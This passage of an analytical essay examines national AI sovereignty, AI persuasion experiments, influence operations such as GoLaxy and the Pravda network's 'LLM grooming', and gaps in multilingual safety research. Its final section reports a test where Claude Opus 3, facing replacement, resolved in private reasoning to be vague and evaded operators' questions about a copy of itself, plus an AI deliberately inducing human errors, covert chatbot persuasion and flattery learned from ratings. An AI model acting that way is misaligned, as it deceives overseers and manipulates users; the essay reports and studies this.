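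Buying from China instead would leave Russia dependent on another supplier that could cut it off. Ilyinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Geopolitics*, warns that Chinese technology could strengthen Russia's surveillance and cyber security but endanger its independence in the long run. (Alexander Ilyinsky is not Andrei Ilnitsky, the theorist of mental war.) Ilyinsky adds, unusually for a Russian author on this subject, that countries which adopt Chinese systems may watch and control their citizens more closely. American technology gives access to advanced research but comes with political conditions. He therefore recommends that Russia, India and Brazil combine the best practices of both powers, develop sovereign technology and form partnerships with other countries.

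### One answer from ChatGPT

The complaint that foreign technology carries foreign values is older than AI. In 1980 a UNESCO commission reported on the imbalance in world communications, and Russian scholars still cite it as a warning that Western control of information technology lets Western countries define the world's problems for everyone else. In *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, Baysha and Trofimov (2026), both at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, start from that report and ask whether ChatGPT has the same effect.

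Baysha and Trofimov gave the free version of GPT-5 one prompt, in English, asking it to act as a political consultant on Russian-Ukrainian relations and describe the background to the conflict. The answer had to cover what Russia and the West did in the Euromaidan, the protests of 2013–2014 that ended with the fall of President Viktor Yanukovych, and in the war in Donbas. Baysha and Trofimov then examined the 958-word answer with two methods of discourse analysis. They used Norman Fairclough's method to look for unstated assumptions and grammar that hides who did what, and Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe's method to look for chains of ideas presented as belonging together.

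Baysha and Trofimov look most closely at small word choices in ChatGPT's answer. In it, Yanukovych's decision to suspend an agreement with the European Union "triggered protests", which makes the protests seem to have had no organisers. The answer connects the protesters with the rule of law and the fight against corruption, and leaves out the extremism and dependence on the West that their opponents saw. It describes Russia as wanting to keep Ukraine in its "strategic orbit" and the West as supporting the protesters' demands. Baysha and Trofimov conclude that ChatGPT produced a black-and-white story and repeated an image of Russia already standard in Western politics.

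A careful editor would question the contrast between a scheming Russia and a helpful West. But the study can't show how ChatGPT usually describes the war, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and Baysha and Trofimov analysed only one. They did not repeat the prompt, try it in Russian or Ukrainian, or give it to a Chinese or Russian model.

Baysha and Trofimov also judge neutrality by their own account of events, which is disputed. They regard the change of government as a coup in which radical nationalists played the decisive part. They object to calling the rebels in Donbas "separatist" because they believe the rebels wanted a federal Ukraine, but the rebels' leaders proclaimed independent republics in Donetsk and Luhansk in 2014. They also claim that half of Ukraine's population did not support the protests, but the survey they cite covered only the south-eastern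 regions.

The answer was also less one-sided than they suggest. They themselves report that it mentioned that Yanukovych's removal did not follow every constitutional procedure, that people in Donbas feared cultural marginalisation, and that Russia saw Ukraine's military cooperation with NATO as an existential threat. A better test would put the question to American, Chinese and Russian models many times, in several languages, and have readers rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

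Even a well-designed test would have to separate bias from accuracy. Baysha and Trofimov cite a researcher, Huang, who asked ChatGPT how to teach students about 4 June 1989 in China and objected that the answer used the word "massacre", a term central to Western official accounts. China's government counted 241 dead. Soldiers had fired on largely unarmed crowds, so "massacre" is also an ordinary English word for what happened. A model that avoided it would reflect the Chinese government's values instead of the American government's.

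### China as customer and supplier

China depends on other countries for some parts of AI and supplies other parts to them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. Software adds to the dependence, because most developers program with tools made for chips from Nvidia, an American company. A laboratory that switches to Chinese chips has to rework much of its code.

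This is why Xi Jinping wants chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", and why TC260 listed foreign disruption of the chip supply as one of AI's inherent risks. Ilyinsky thinks the American controls forced China to innovate faster at home, which could defeat their purpose. If he is right, a supplier that exploits its customers' dependence gives them a strong reason to end it. China also had more time to prepare than Russia. *Autonomy as a Condition for Development of National Digital Platforms* contrasts Chinese protectionism with Russia's "forced digital autarky" after 2022. Chinese internet companies grew behind barriers their government had chosen, while Russia had to replace services that were already leaving.

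On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, which was also Washington's concern in June. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

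The draft would restrict deployment more than access, although deployment gives foreign customers more independence. A Brazilian bank could still send questions to a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the Chinese government or the company could end the service at any time. If the bank wanted to run the model on its own servers, where nobody could switch it off, the supplier would need permission to export it.

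### Raw data out, finished models in

Latin Americans had a theory of economic dependence long before they relied on computers. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued around 1950 that the world economy had an industrial centre and a periphery that sold it raw materials. The prices of raw materials tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, so a country that exported copper and imported machines had to sell more and more copper for each machine. Dependency theorists concluded that poorer countries' place in this system helped to keep them poor, and that they were not simply at an earlier stage of the same development as rich countries.

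The pattern carries over easily to AI. People in Peru write posts and reviews, a company in California trains a model on them, and a firm in Lima pays a monthly fee to use it. SELA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a collection from an economic organisation of Latin American and Caribbean states, makes the political version of the argument. In one chapter, the diplomat Alejandro Garofali writes that reliance on technology from other regions limits Latin America's independence in digital diplomacy. In the foreword, SELA says that algorithms reflect the values and interests of their designers.

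In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias give the argument a harsher name, data colonialism. They argue that companies now take human life itself, in the form of data, much as colonial powers took land and labour. They compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*. Spanish conquerors read this declaration to people before taking their land, in a language those people could not understand. Couldry and Mejias do not claim that the violence is comparable, and they see both China and the United States as centres of the new system.

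In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu connect this with the work of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who held that colonial hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge outlived colonial rule. Their best example is the workers who rate disturbing texts, which is partly how companies train chatbots to behave safely. Some of these workers, in Kenya, earned less than two dollars an hour. The texts distressed the workers, and most of the profit from a safer product went elsewhere.

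The comparison with colonialism fits labour better than data. A village that lost its land could no longer farm it, but a Peruvian whose reviews help train a model still has the reviews and may get a useful free service in return. The harm from data comes later, if the company uses the data to manipulate people or charge them more, or if a foreign government obtains it. Companies may also keep data for safety. Anthropic stores what customers do with Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but a client of a São Paulo law firm that uses the model might not care whether Anthropic keeps the firm's files for safety or profit.

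Dependency theory also came with a remedy, import substitution, in which governments protected local industries until they could compete. Latin America tried it for decades with mixed results, and many protected factories still ran on imported machines. Latam-GPT, a regional language model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, has a similar difficulty, because its developers built the first version on Amazon's cloud computers, for about $550,000. President Gabriel Boric presented the model in February 2026. Dozens of institutions contributed, and the developers collected more than eight terabytes of text, much of it from the region. The model is open for others to build on, and its developers don't present it as a rival to ChatGPT.

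Brazil's plan is much larger, with 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) to spend by 2028. The government presented it in July 2024 and published the final version in June 2025. The government wants one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world and language models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese. No Brazilian company makes the advanced chips the supercomputer needs, so it too would depend on foreign suppliers.

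### The same argument in Washington

American politicians now make much the same case against dependence on Chinese AI as Russian and Brazilian officials make against dependence on foreign AI. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report issued on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives. The chairs found that American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

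Two of the four dangers largely disappear when a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because nobody in Beijing can switch the model off and customers' questions can stay within the company. The company still depends on China for the next version, and the model may still carry Chinese values or hidden faults. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike sells protection against this kind of risk, but it did not claim that the fault was deliberate. It suggested that the fault might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Party's line. An inspector who looked only for deliberate sabotage could miss such a fault.

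A domestic supplier can also refuse its government. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic would not let the American armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by placing the company on a supply-chain blacklist. A defence official could reasonably call reliance on such a supplier dangerous, while a citizen who feared surveillance might welcome the refusal.

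### What a national model solves

A model built and run at home would help with each of the four dangers, though it would remove none of them completely.

| Danger | What a national model changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | No foreign government can switch off the model | Most countries still import the chips |
| Extraction | Questions and files can stay in the country | The developer or the state can read them |
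| Foreign values | Developers can choose local texts and languages | The developers have values too |
| Hidden faults | Inspectors can examine how the model was made | Unintended faults, including misalignment |

Protection against foreign values is the least certain benefit of building AI at home. Baysha and Trofimov mention a study in which German researchers found a strong leftward lean in a model by Mistral, a French company, at a time when right-wing parties were gaining support in Europe. The researchers thought the lean came from the training texts and was unintended. A company can build a model at home and still fail to represent the people who live there. Latam-GPT's makers face a similar problem, because there is far more text in Spanish and Portuguese than in Quechua.

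Cost is a greater obstacle. Dementiev (2022), a Russian economist who compares AI investment in Russia, China and the United States, argues that the nature of digital markets forces any country that wants to dominate them to act quickly and spend heavily. Ilyinsky's own figures cast doubt on his recommendation, though he does not compare them. Stargate, an American project to build computing centres for AI, may cost up to $500 billion. Russia's federal budget for 2024 set aside 5.2 billion roubles for developing AI, less than $60 million. Russian companies also spend their own money, but nowhere near as much as Stargate. A national model also goes out of date quickly, so the government has to keep paying or leave its hospitals and engineers with worse tools than their competitors abroad.

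Most governments can get some protection for less. A ministry could keep copies of open-weight models from two countries on its own computers, adapt them to local languages, and test them before each important use. It would not have the best model in the world, but it could keep working if either supplier withdrew. Full independence makes more sense for nuclear command or military intelligence, where a cut-off or hidden fault could be disastrous, than for routine translation. Bezrukov and colleagues' minimum goal is close to this selective approach and far cheaper than their maximum goal.

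Sovereignty also gives power to whoever runs the national system. In *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, Epifanova and Dietrich (2022) identify two aims in Moscow's policy, technological independence and control of information, and think the regime's treatment of the internet as a security matter is fatal for innovation. They write for a German foreign-policy institute, but Russian evidence is consistent with their account. In *Constructing Digital Sovereignty in Russian and Chinese Media*, Popova, Ustyuzhantseva and Gao (2025), all of Tomsk State University, used software to find clusters of words in more than 2,800 media texts about digital sovereignty. The most significant cluster in the Russian texts concerned the blocking of social networks and included words such as "censorship", "right" and "freedom". Replacing foreign software came third. The Chinese texts put more emphasis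 on technology and economic leadership.

Popova and colleagues took the Russian texts from a large database but searched Baidu by hand for the Chinese ones, so the two samples may not be equally representative. Their material also ends in 2021, before Russia lost its foreign suppliers, and Russian journalists have probably written more about chips since then. Still, the early coverage suggests that before independence became urgent, officials and legislators wanted control over what Russians could read.

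A Russian company whose model gave the Ukrainian account of the invasion would risk prosecution under the law on false information about the armed forces. Its customers would be safe from an order by the US Commerce Department, but they would get only the Russian government's version of the war. The security services might also find out much more easily who had asked about it.

Whether a national model is better than a foreign one depends on what citizens can do if it is misused. Brazilians have no say in American elections or Commerce Department orders, but they can vote against their own government. Their courts and journalists can also investigate a ministry that misuses a national model, as federal police investigated ABIN over its tracking of mobile phones. Russians have far fewer ways to object, so using a national model could leave them more exposed to the state that reads their questions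 than using a foreign model would.

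## Can AI shift the beliefs of a whole population?

Governments that want their own AI often fear that whoever runs a foreign model could change what their citizens believe. Theorists of mental war and cognitive warfare go further and believe an attacker could change a nation's whole outlook. Experiments show that AI is very good at changing minds in conversation. There is much less evidence that anyone has used it to shift a population's opinions, and most of that evidence points to small effects.

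### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of AI's persuasive power, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

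The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. No group of people came close.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This only reduced the AI's lead. The debaters matched the AI only when it had to write short messages at human speed. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

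AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12. Propagandists could benefit, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

Russian and Chinese writers put more hope, or fear, in personal targeting, although the evidence for it is weaker. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. Their views moved by about 10 points on average. Packing answers with facts made the models more persuasive, but tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and background made little difference. An army might therefore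 do about as well with a good prompt as with psychological profiles that took years to build.

AI can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI increased it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But giving up £1 or less is a small sacrifice, and information-heavy conversations, which work best for changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act.

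### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation and stayed for it. A foreign government that wanted to influence people through a chatbot would probably have to do it while they were asking for recipes or help with homework. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people, whom they assigned at random to three groups:

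- People in one group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it covertly argued against the user's existing view.
- Those in another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The rest used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

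We can't tell from these averages alone whether covert argument is weak or merely rare, since people may seldom raise an economic policy with a chatbot. The distinction hardly matters for an influence campaign on such a policy, because users would seldom raise it then either. It matters more for a subject that people ask about often. During a war, users might bring up the fighting every day, and the covert effect could be larger.

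### From a conversation to a country

Political scientists have long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. Most persuasion experiments measure acceptance, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. A real-world operator has to find a channel that reaches the public and get people's attention. Even then, the effect may fade, or someone else may talk people out of it.

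Lack of attention severely limits how many people AI can persuade. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those voters replied.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still larger than the effect of human persuaders, which had become too small to detect. After about four and a half months, AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

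In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. These improved a lot when the AI argued against the theory but changed little when it argued for it, so the false belief may spread less from person to person than its correction does.

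To see how much these limits matter, suppose that an electorate of 20 million is evenly divided over a treaty, and a foreign government wants to win over the 10 million opponents. It could text all of them or take control of a chatbot that 6 million of them use. The table combines the campaign's reply rate with the shifts Velez and colleagues measured.

| | Text messages | Covert control of a chatbot |
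|---|---|---|
| Opponents reached | 10 million | 6 million |
| Share who take part | 1.7% reply | All, as ordinary users |
| Change among those who take part | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Opponents who change sides | 35,700 | 60,000 |

The first result is a high estimate because it assumes that everyone who replies will talk for as long as a paid participant. Even that result would change the margin by only about 0.36 percentage points. If the shift faded as quickly as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 5,000 of the 35,700 people would still support the treaty some months later. A rival campaign with the same software could win many of those people back.

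The second result is less certain, since a study of 3,160 people can barely distinguish an effect of one percentage point from none. If the effect is real, covert control of a popular chatbot would achieve more than the text messages, even though each user would hardly change. This gives some support to the worry about who runs a country's chatbots. Either method could decide a vote as close as Georgia's in 2020, which Joe Biden won by about a quarter of a percentage point. But either would leave more than 99% of the treaty's opponents opposed, far short of occupying a nation's consciousness.

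Reaching people still costs money, so AI does not make persuasion nearly free. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. That saving is useful for a political party, but it hardly makes AI persuasion a new form of war.

Most experiments so far involve one conversation, or one topic over a few weeks, so a campaign that used every medium for years might achieve more. A government is best placed to run such a campaign on its own citizens, because it can require schools and broadcasters to carry a message, repeat the message before its effect fades, and punish people who contradict it.

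### Elections and forums

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to change it, and mark the comments that succeed. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human comments succeeded about 3% of the time, ordinary AI comments 17%, and AI comments tailored to the user's age, gender and politics 18%. Apparently nobody noticed that AI had written them. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry over experimenting on people without their consent.

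This result shows that AI can also persuade people outside the laboratory, and again that personal targeting adds little. But people who visit that forum are asking others to argue with them, so they are among the most receptive audiences on the internet.

Tadepalli finds little sign that AI has influenced elections. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Republicans lost badly and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. He takes this as evidence that the advertisements had little effect. The evidence is weak, because the Republicans might have done even worse without them, and polls miss for many reasons. Most of the money also went on advertisements, whereas the best experimental results come from conversations. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla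 and Le (2026) found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

Tadepalli has better evidence on foreign operations. In its first report on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, OpenAI described five and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the ones it misses may be more effective.

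### GoLaxy's brochure

Evidence that an influence operation exists is much easier to find than evidence that it works. Investigators can count fake accounts, posts and files on politicians. To measure the operation's effect, they also need to know what people would have believed without it, which usually requires a comparison group. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute lists reported cases of AI in influence operations and terrorist recruitment, but points out that these cases don't show how effective such influence might be.

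The case of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how easily people confuse the two. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked them, and most of the dated pages are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

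The documents describe much of what Chinese military theorists had proposed. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. GoLaxy held files on 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. It planned at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English. Its listed clients included Base 311, the psychological warfare unit whose writers had called in 2019 for automated accounts.

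In a New York Times essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote that a new era had begun in which "A.I.-generated narratives shift the political landscape without drawing attention". This is a claim about effects, but the documents are mainly about tools, plans and targets. Vanderbilt University (2025) was more careful, saying that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" its campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election work, though it also began removing references to its national security work from its website.

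Part of the material appears to be a pitch to senior figures at the Academy, and people who want funding tend to describe their product as finished. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to GoLaxy, two of them because the company's own engineers had followed or befriended them. Better-hidden accounts may exist, but nobody can count them as evidence. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the known accounts were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating convincing fake people on Facebook and was short of money.

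Ohlberg also explains why such companies can prosper without persuading any foreigners. Chinese courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices buy software to monitor online criticism, because an uncontrolled scandal can damage an official's career. These sales show that officials fear public opinion, but they are not evidence that bots can change it abroad.

The files could still do harm. GoLaxy said that around the time of the 2020 national security law, it had searched through 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong to find about 3,000 key people. A list like that would help the police even if the fake accounts never changed anyone's mind.

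Taiwan is the obvious place to look for effects because it is the main target. According to an AI Incident Database entry, GoLaxy recommended messages to weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party before the elections of January 2024. The party's candidate, William Lai, won the presidency with about 40% of the vote, but the party lost its majority in the legislature. Neither result is good evidence of whether cognitive warfare works, because Taiwanese voters also cared about housing, wages and the eight years the party had already been in power. Taiwan's count of disinformation during Nancy Pelosi's visit doesn't show an effect either, because it measures what China sent, not how many people believed it.

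GoLaxy's documents make a better test possible. The Taipei Times (2025) cites a Japanese newspaper's report that the documents include propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election. Researchers who know the themes in advance could survey the same voters before and after a campaign and compare those who saw its posts with similar voters who did not.

### Propaganda that chatbots read

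The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. McKenzie Sadeghi, a researcher who has studied it, says it has published millions of articles. Hardly anyone reads them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, warned that the real audience was probably AI models, which might be trained on the articles or find them in a web search. It called this "LLM (large language model) grooming".

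The idea is clever because it avoids the problem of getting people's attention. Someone who ignores a stranger's text message may still ask a chatbot about the war in Ukraine and trust the answer.

Two audits in 2025 reached different conclusions about whether LLM grooming works. In March, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a small audit that found little evidence of grooming. It concluded that when chatbots referred to Kremlin-linked websites, the usual reason was a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published almost nothing.

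The audits measured somewhat different things. NewsGuard tested chatbots on stories that the network had spread, so it measured their performance on some of the hardest cases. Its result is little guide to how often an ordinary user meets Russian propaganda. It also can't show that the network caused the false answers, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere and a chatbot could have found the originals.

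But propagandists can also exploit a data void deliberately. If a propagandist invents a scandal in a village that no journalist has visited, the only articles about it will be the propagandist's own. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, describes how a false story that has spread widely on fringe sites can fill such a gap and end up in AI summaries. The propagandist then succeeds without changing how the model was trained.

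The remedy depends on the cause. If grooming were the problem, AI companies would have to filter their training data. For data voids, it would help more if chatbots warned users about weak sources and journalists reported on obscure rumours. To find out which cause matters more, researchers could ask the same model the same questions with web search on and off. False answers that disappear when search is off come from the search results, while the rest come from training.

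Both audits, including the one that produced NewsGuard's high figure, measured what chatbots wrote, not what people believed. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of slanted answers had little effect.

### Confusion and exhaustion

Defenders of these theories can reply that opinion surveys measure the wrong thing. An attacker may want people to distrust everyone, stop following the news, or hesitate when the government tells them to evacuate, and may not care whether they support a policy. A resident of Taipei whose views on China never change could still be too tired of contradictory reports to act on a real warning.

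AI may be able to create doubt more easily than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to make people more or less sure of views they already held. It made them less confident but never more so, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. However, the participants had agreed to a conversation, and being less certain about housing policy isn't the same as being confused and was probably an improvement for some of them.

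Bots can also make it harder for people to post or find information, without persuading them of anything. Ohlberg notes that networks of fake accounts can act as a kind of censorship by flooding a forum or reporting someone's posts in large numbers. Chinese networks have tried to drown out news of protests this way. Researchers can measure the effect directly by counting the genuine posts about a protest in the first hundred search results before and during a flood.

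Claims about confusion and exhaustion need different measures from claims about opinion, and their defenders should say in advance which results would count against them. An experiment could put volunteers through a simulated emergency. Everyone would receive an official warning that the tap water was unsafe. Some would also receive contradictory rumours, and others the same number of messages about football. If only the rumours made people slower to boil their water, the cause would be confusion. If the football messages slowed people as much, the cause would be the number of messages, and a government could reduce the problem by sending its warnings through a separate channel.

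Exhaustion takes longer to develop, and researchers can't ethically expose thousands of people to months of hostile propaganda, but they could hide propaganda that people already see. Half of a large group of volunteers in Taiwan would get a filter that hid posts from suspected bot networks, and the other half would get an identical-looking filter that hid random advertisements. After six months, the researchers would compare how well each group could tell true reports from false ones, how much news they still followed, and how much they trusted an accurate official statement. A clear difference would be the first good evidence that such campaigns wear people down. If a large trial found no difference, that would count against any effect that is supposed to appear within months, though Ilnitsky could still say that mental war takes generations.

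## Does English-language alignment research ignore these threats?

People who accuse alignment researchers of ignoring the rest of the world may mean that researchers test AI systems mostly in English, that they don't cite authors who write in other languages, or that they don't study the threats those authors describe. These are separate accusations, since a researcher could test a chatbot in Russian without having heard of Ilnitsky, or study propaganda without reading Chinese. The first accusation is largely true, and the second seems to be. The third is mostly false, with a few important exceptions.

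### The languages researchers study

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language and computing. The reviewers searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", discarded the 28% of papers that were on other topics, and recorded which languages the rest covered.

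English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish mostly appeared in papers that tested many languages at once, which left little room to examine what is particular to each language. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, while every paper that covered other languages did. Because of this omission, a reader could easily assume that a safeguard tested in English also works in other languages.

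English-language alignment research often doesn't ignore these threats. Yong and colleagues reproduce earlier test results in which a higher score means fewer harmful answers. ChatGPT scored 99 in English, 91.9 in Chinese, 91.5 in Spanish and 87.5 in Russian. Vicuna, an open model, scored 94 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. The tests did not cover Portuguese. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones probably do better, but developers publish little about how safe they are in other languages. Of 24 leading models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and testing in several of them. Someone running an influence campaign could respond to a chatbot's refusal in English by asking again in Spanish.

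The review may understate the imbalance in the field as a whole, because Yong and colleagues chose conferences likely to cover the most languages. It may also overstate the imbalance, since their search would miss a paper on hate speech in Portuguese that never used the word "safety". The main limitation is that they counted the languages researchers study, not the languages they read. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers neglect Russian-speaking AI users, but it can't show whether they neglect Russian strategists' work.

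### The authors they cite

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* aims to summarise the world's research, so its reference list is a reasonable place to look for those authors. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, including China, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Spain, but not Russia.

Bengio and colleagues list 1,451 references. Of the first 644, one links to a page in Chinese, ByteDance's presentation of its Doubao model, and none links to a work in Russian, Spanish or Portuguese. None of their titles mentions cognitive warfare. The references follow the order of the text, so these 644 include the sources for the sections on manipulation and cyberattacks, where security scholars are most likely to be cited. Later chapters may cite more security scholars, and nobody seems to have published a count of the whole list.

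The same 644 references include many English-language papers by Chinese engineers at companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They include nothing by Timothy Thomas, François du Cluzel or Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who have written at length in English about reflexive control, cognitive warfare and Chinese cognitive domain operations. Their work needs no translation, so the gap seems to lie at least as much between disciplines as between languages. Machine learning researchers look for experiments with a comparison group, while military scholars mostly interpret doctrine and past operations, and the two groups publish in different places.

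Two of the experts who answered Pashentsev's 2021 questionnaire, Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, are on the list, but for a paper on companion chatbots. Citations in the other direction are easier to find. Authors in both Moscow and Madrid cite the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues.

A review of scientific evidence has good reason to leave out an untestable theory like mental war, but less reason to leave out texts that show what armed forces want to build. Base 311's proposal to automate fake accounts, for example, is evidence of intentions, which persuasion experiments can't provide. On hostile states, Bengio and colleagues cite threat assessments from American intelligence and the European Union's diplomatic service, which may well be accurate but come from those states' opponents.

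### Familiar threats under other names

English-speaking researchers study many of the same threats without calling them information confrontation or cognitive warfare. The table compares concerns from the other literatures with the risk sections of the 2026 report.

| Concern | Section in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Fraud with deepfakes | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Foreign manipulation of beliefs | Influence and manipulation |
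| Attacks on computers and power grids | Cyberattacks |
| AI that escapes human control | Loss of control |
| People who stop thinking for themselves | Risks to human autonomy |
| Loss of access to foreign AI | None |
| Extraction of data by foreign companies | None |
| Erosion of national identity or ideology | None |

Some of the gaps are recent. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had sections on the global divide in AI research, market concentration and privacy. The second edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and left broader concerns to other bodies, such as a new UN scientific panel.

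The section on manipulation overlaps most with the security literature. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. A Russian officer could describe a psychological operation in the same words. But the English-language work considers a wider range of manipulators, including governments, criminals and AI systems that nobody meant to be manipulative. For example, developers who train a chatbot on users' ratings may teach it to flatter people, because people tend to rate flattery highly.

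An AI system might also manipulate the people in charge of it. In one laboratory test, researchers told the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and let it learn that its operators planned to replace it. Posing as management, they then asked how a copy of it had reached another server. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it would be best to be vague, and replied that it was not entirely sure how that could have happened. In another experiment, 108 people worked with long documents and an AI that was trying to cause them to make mistakes. In half an hour it raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. An officer trained in reflexive control would recognise such manipulation as an attack on a commander's decisions, carried out here by the commander's own assistant.

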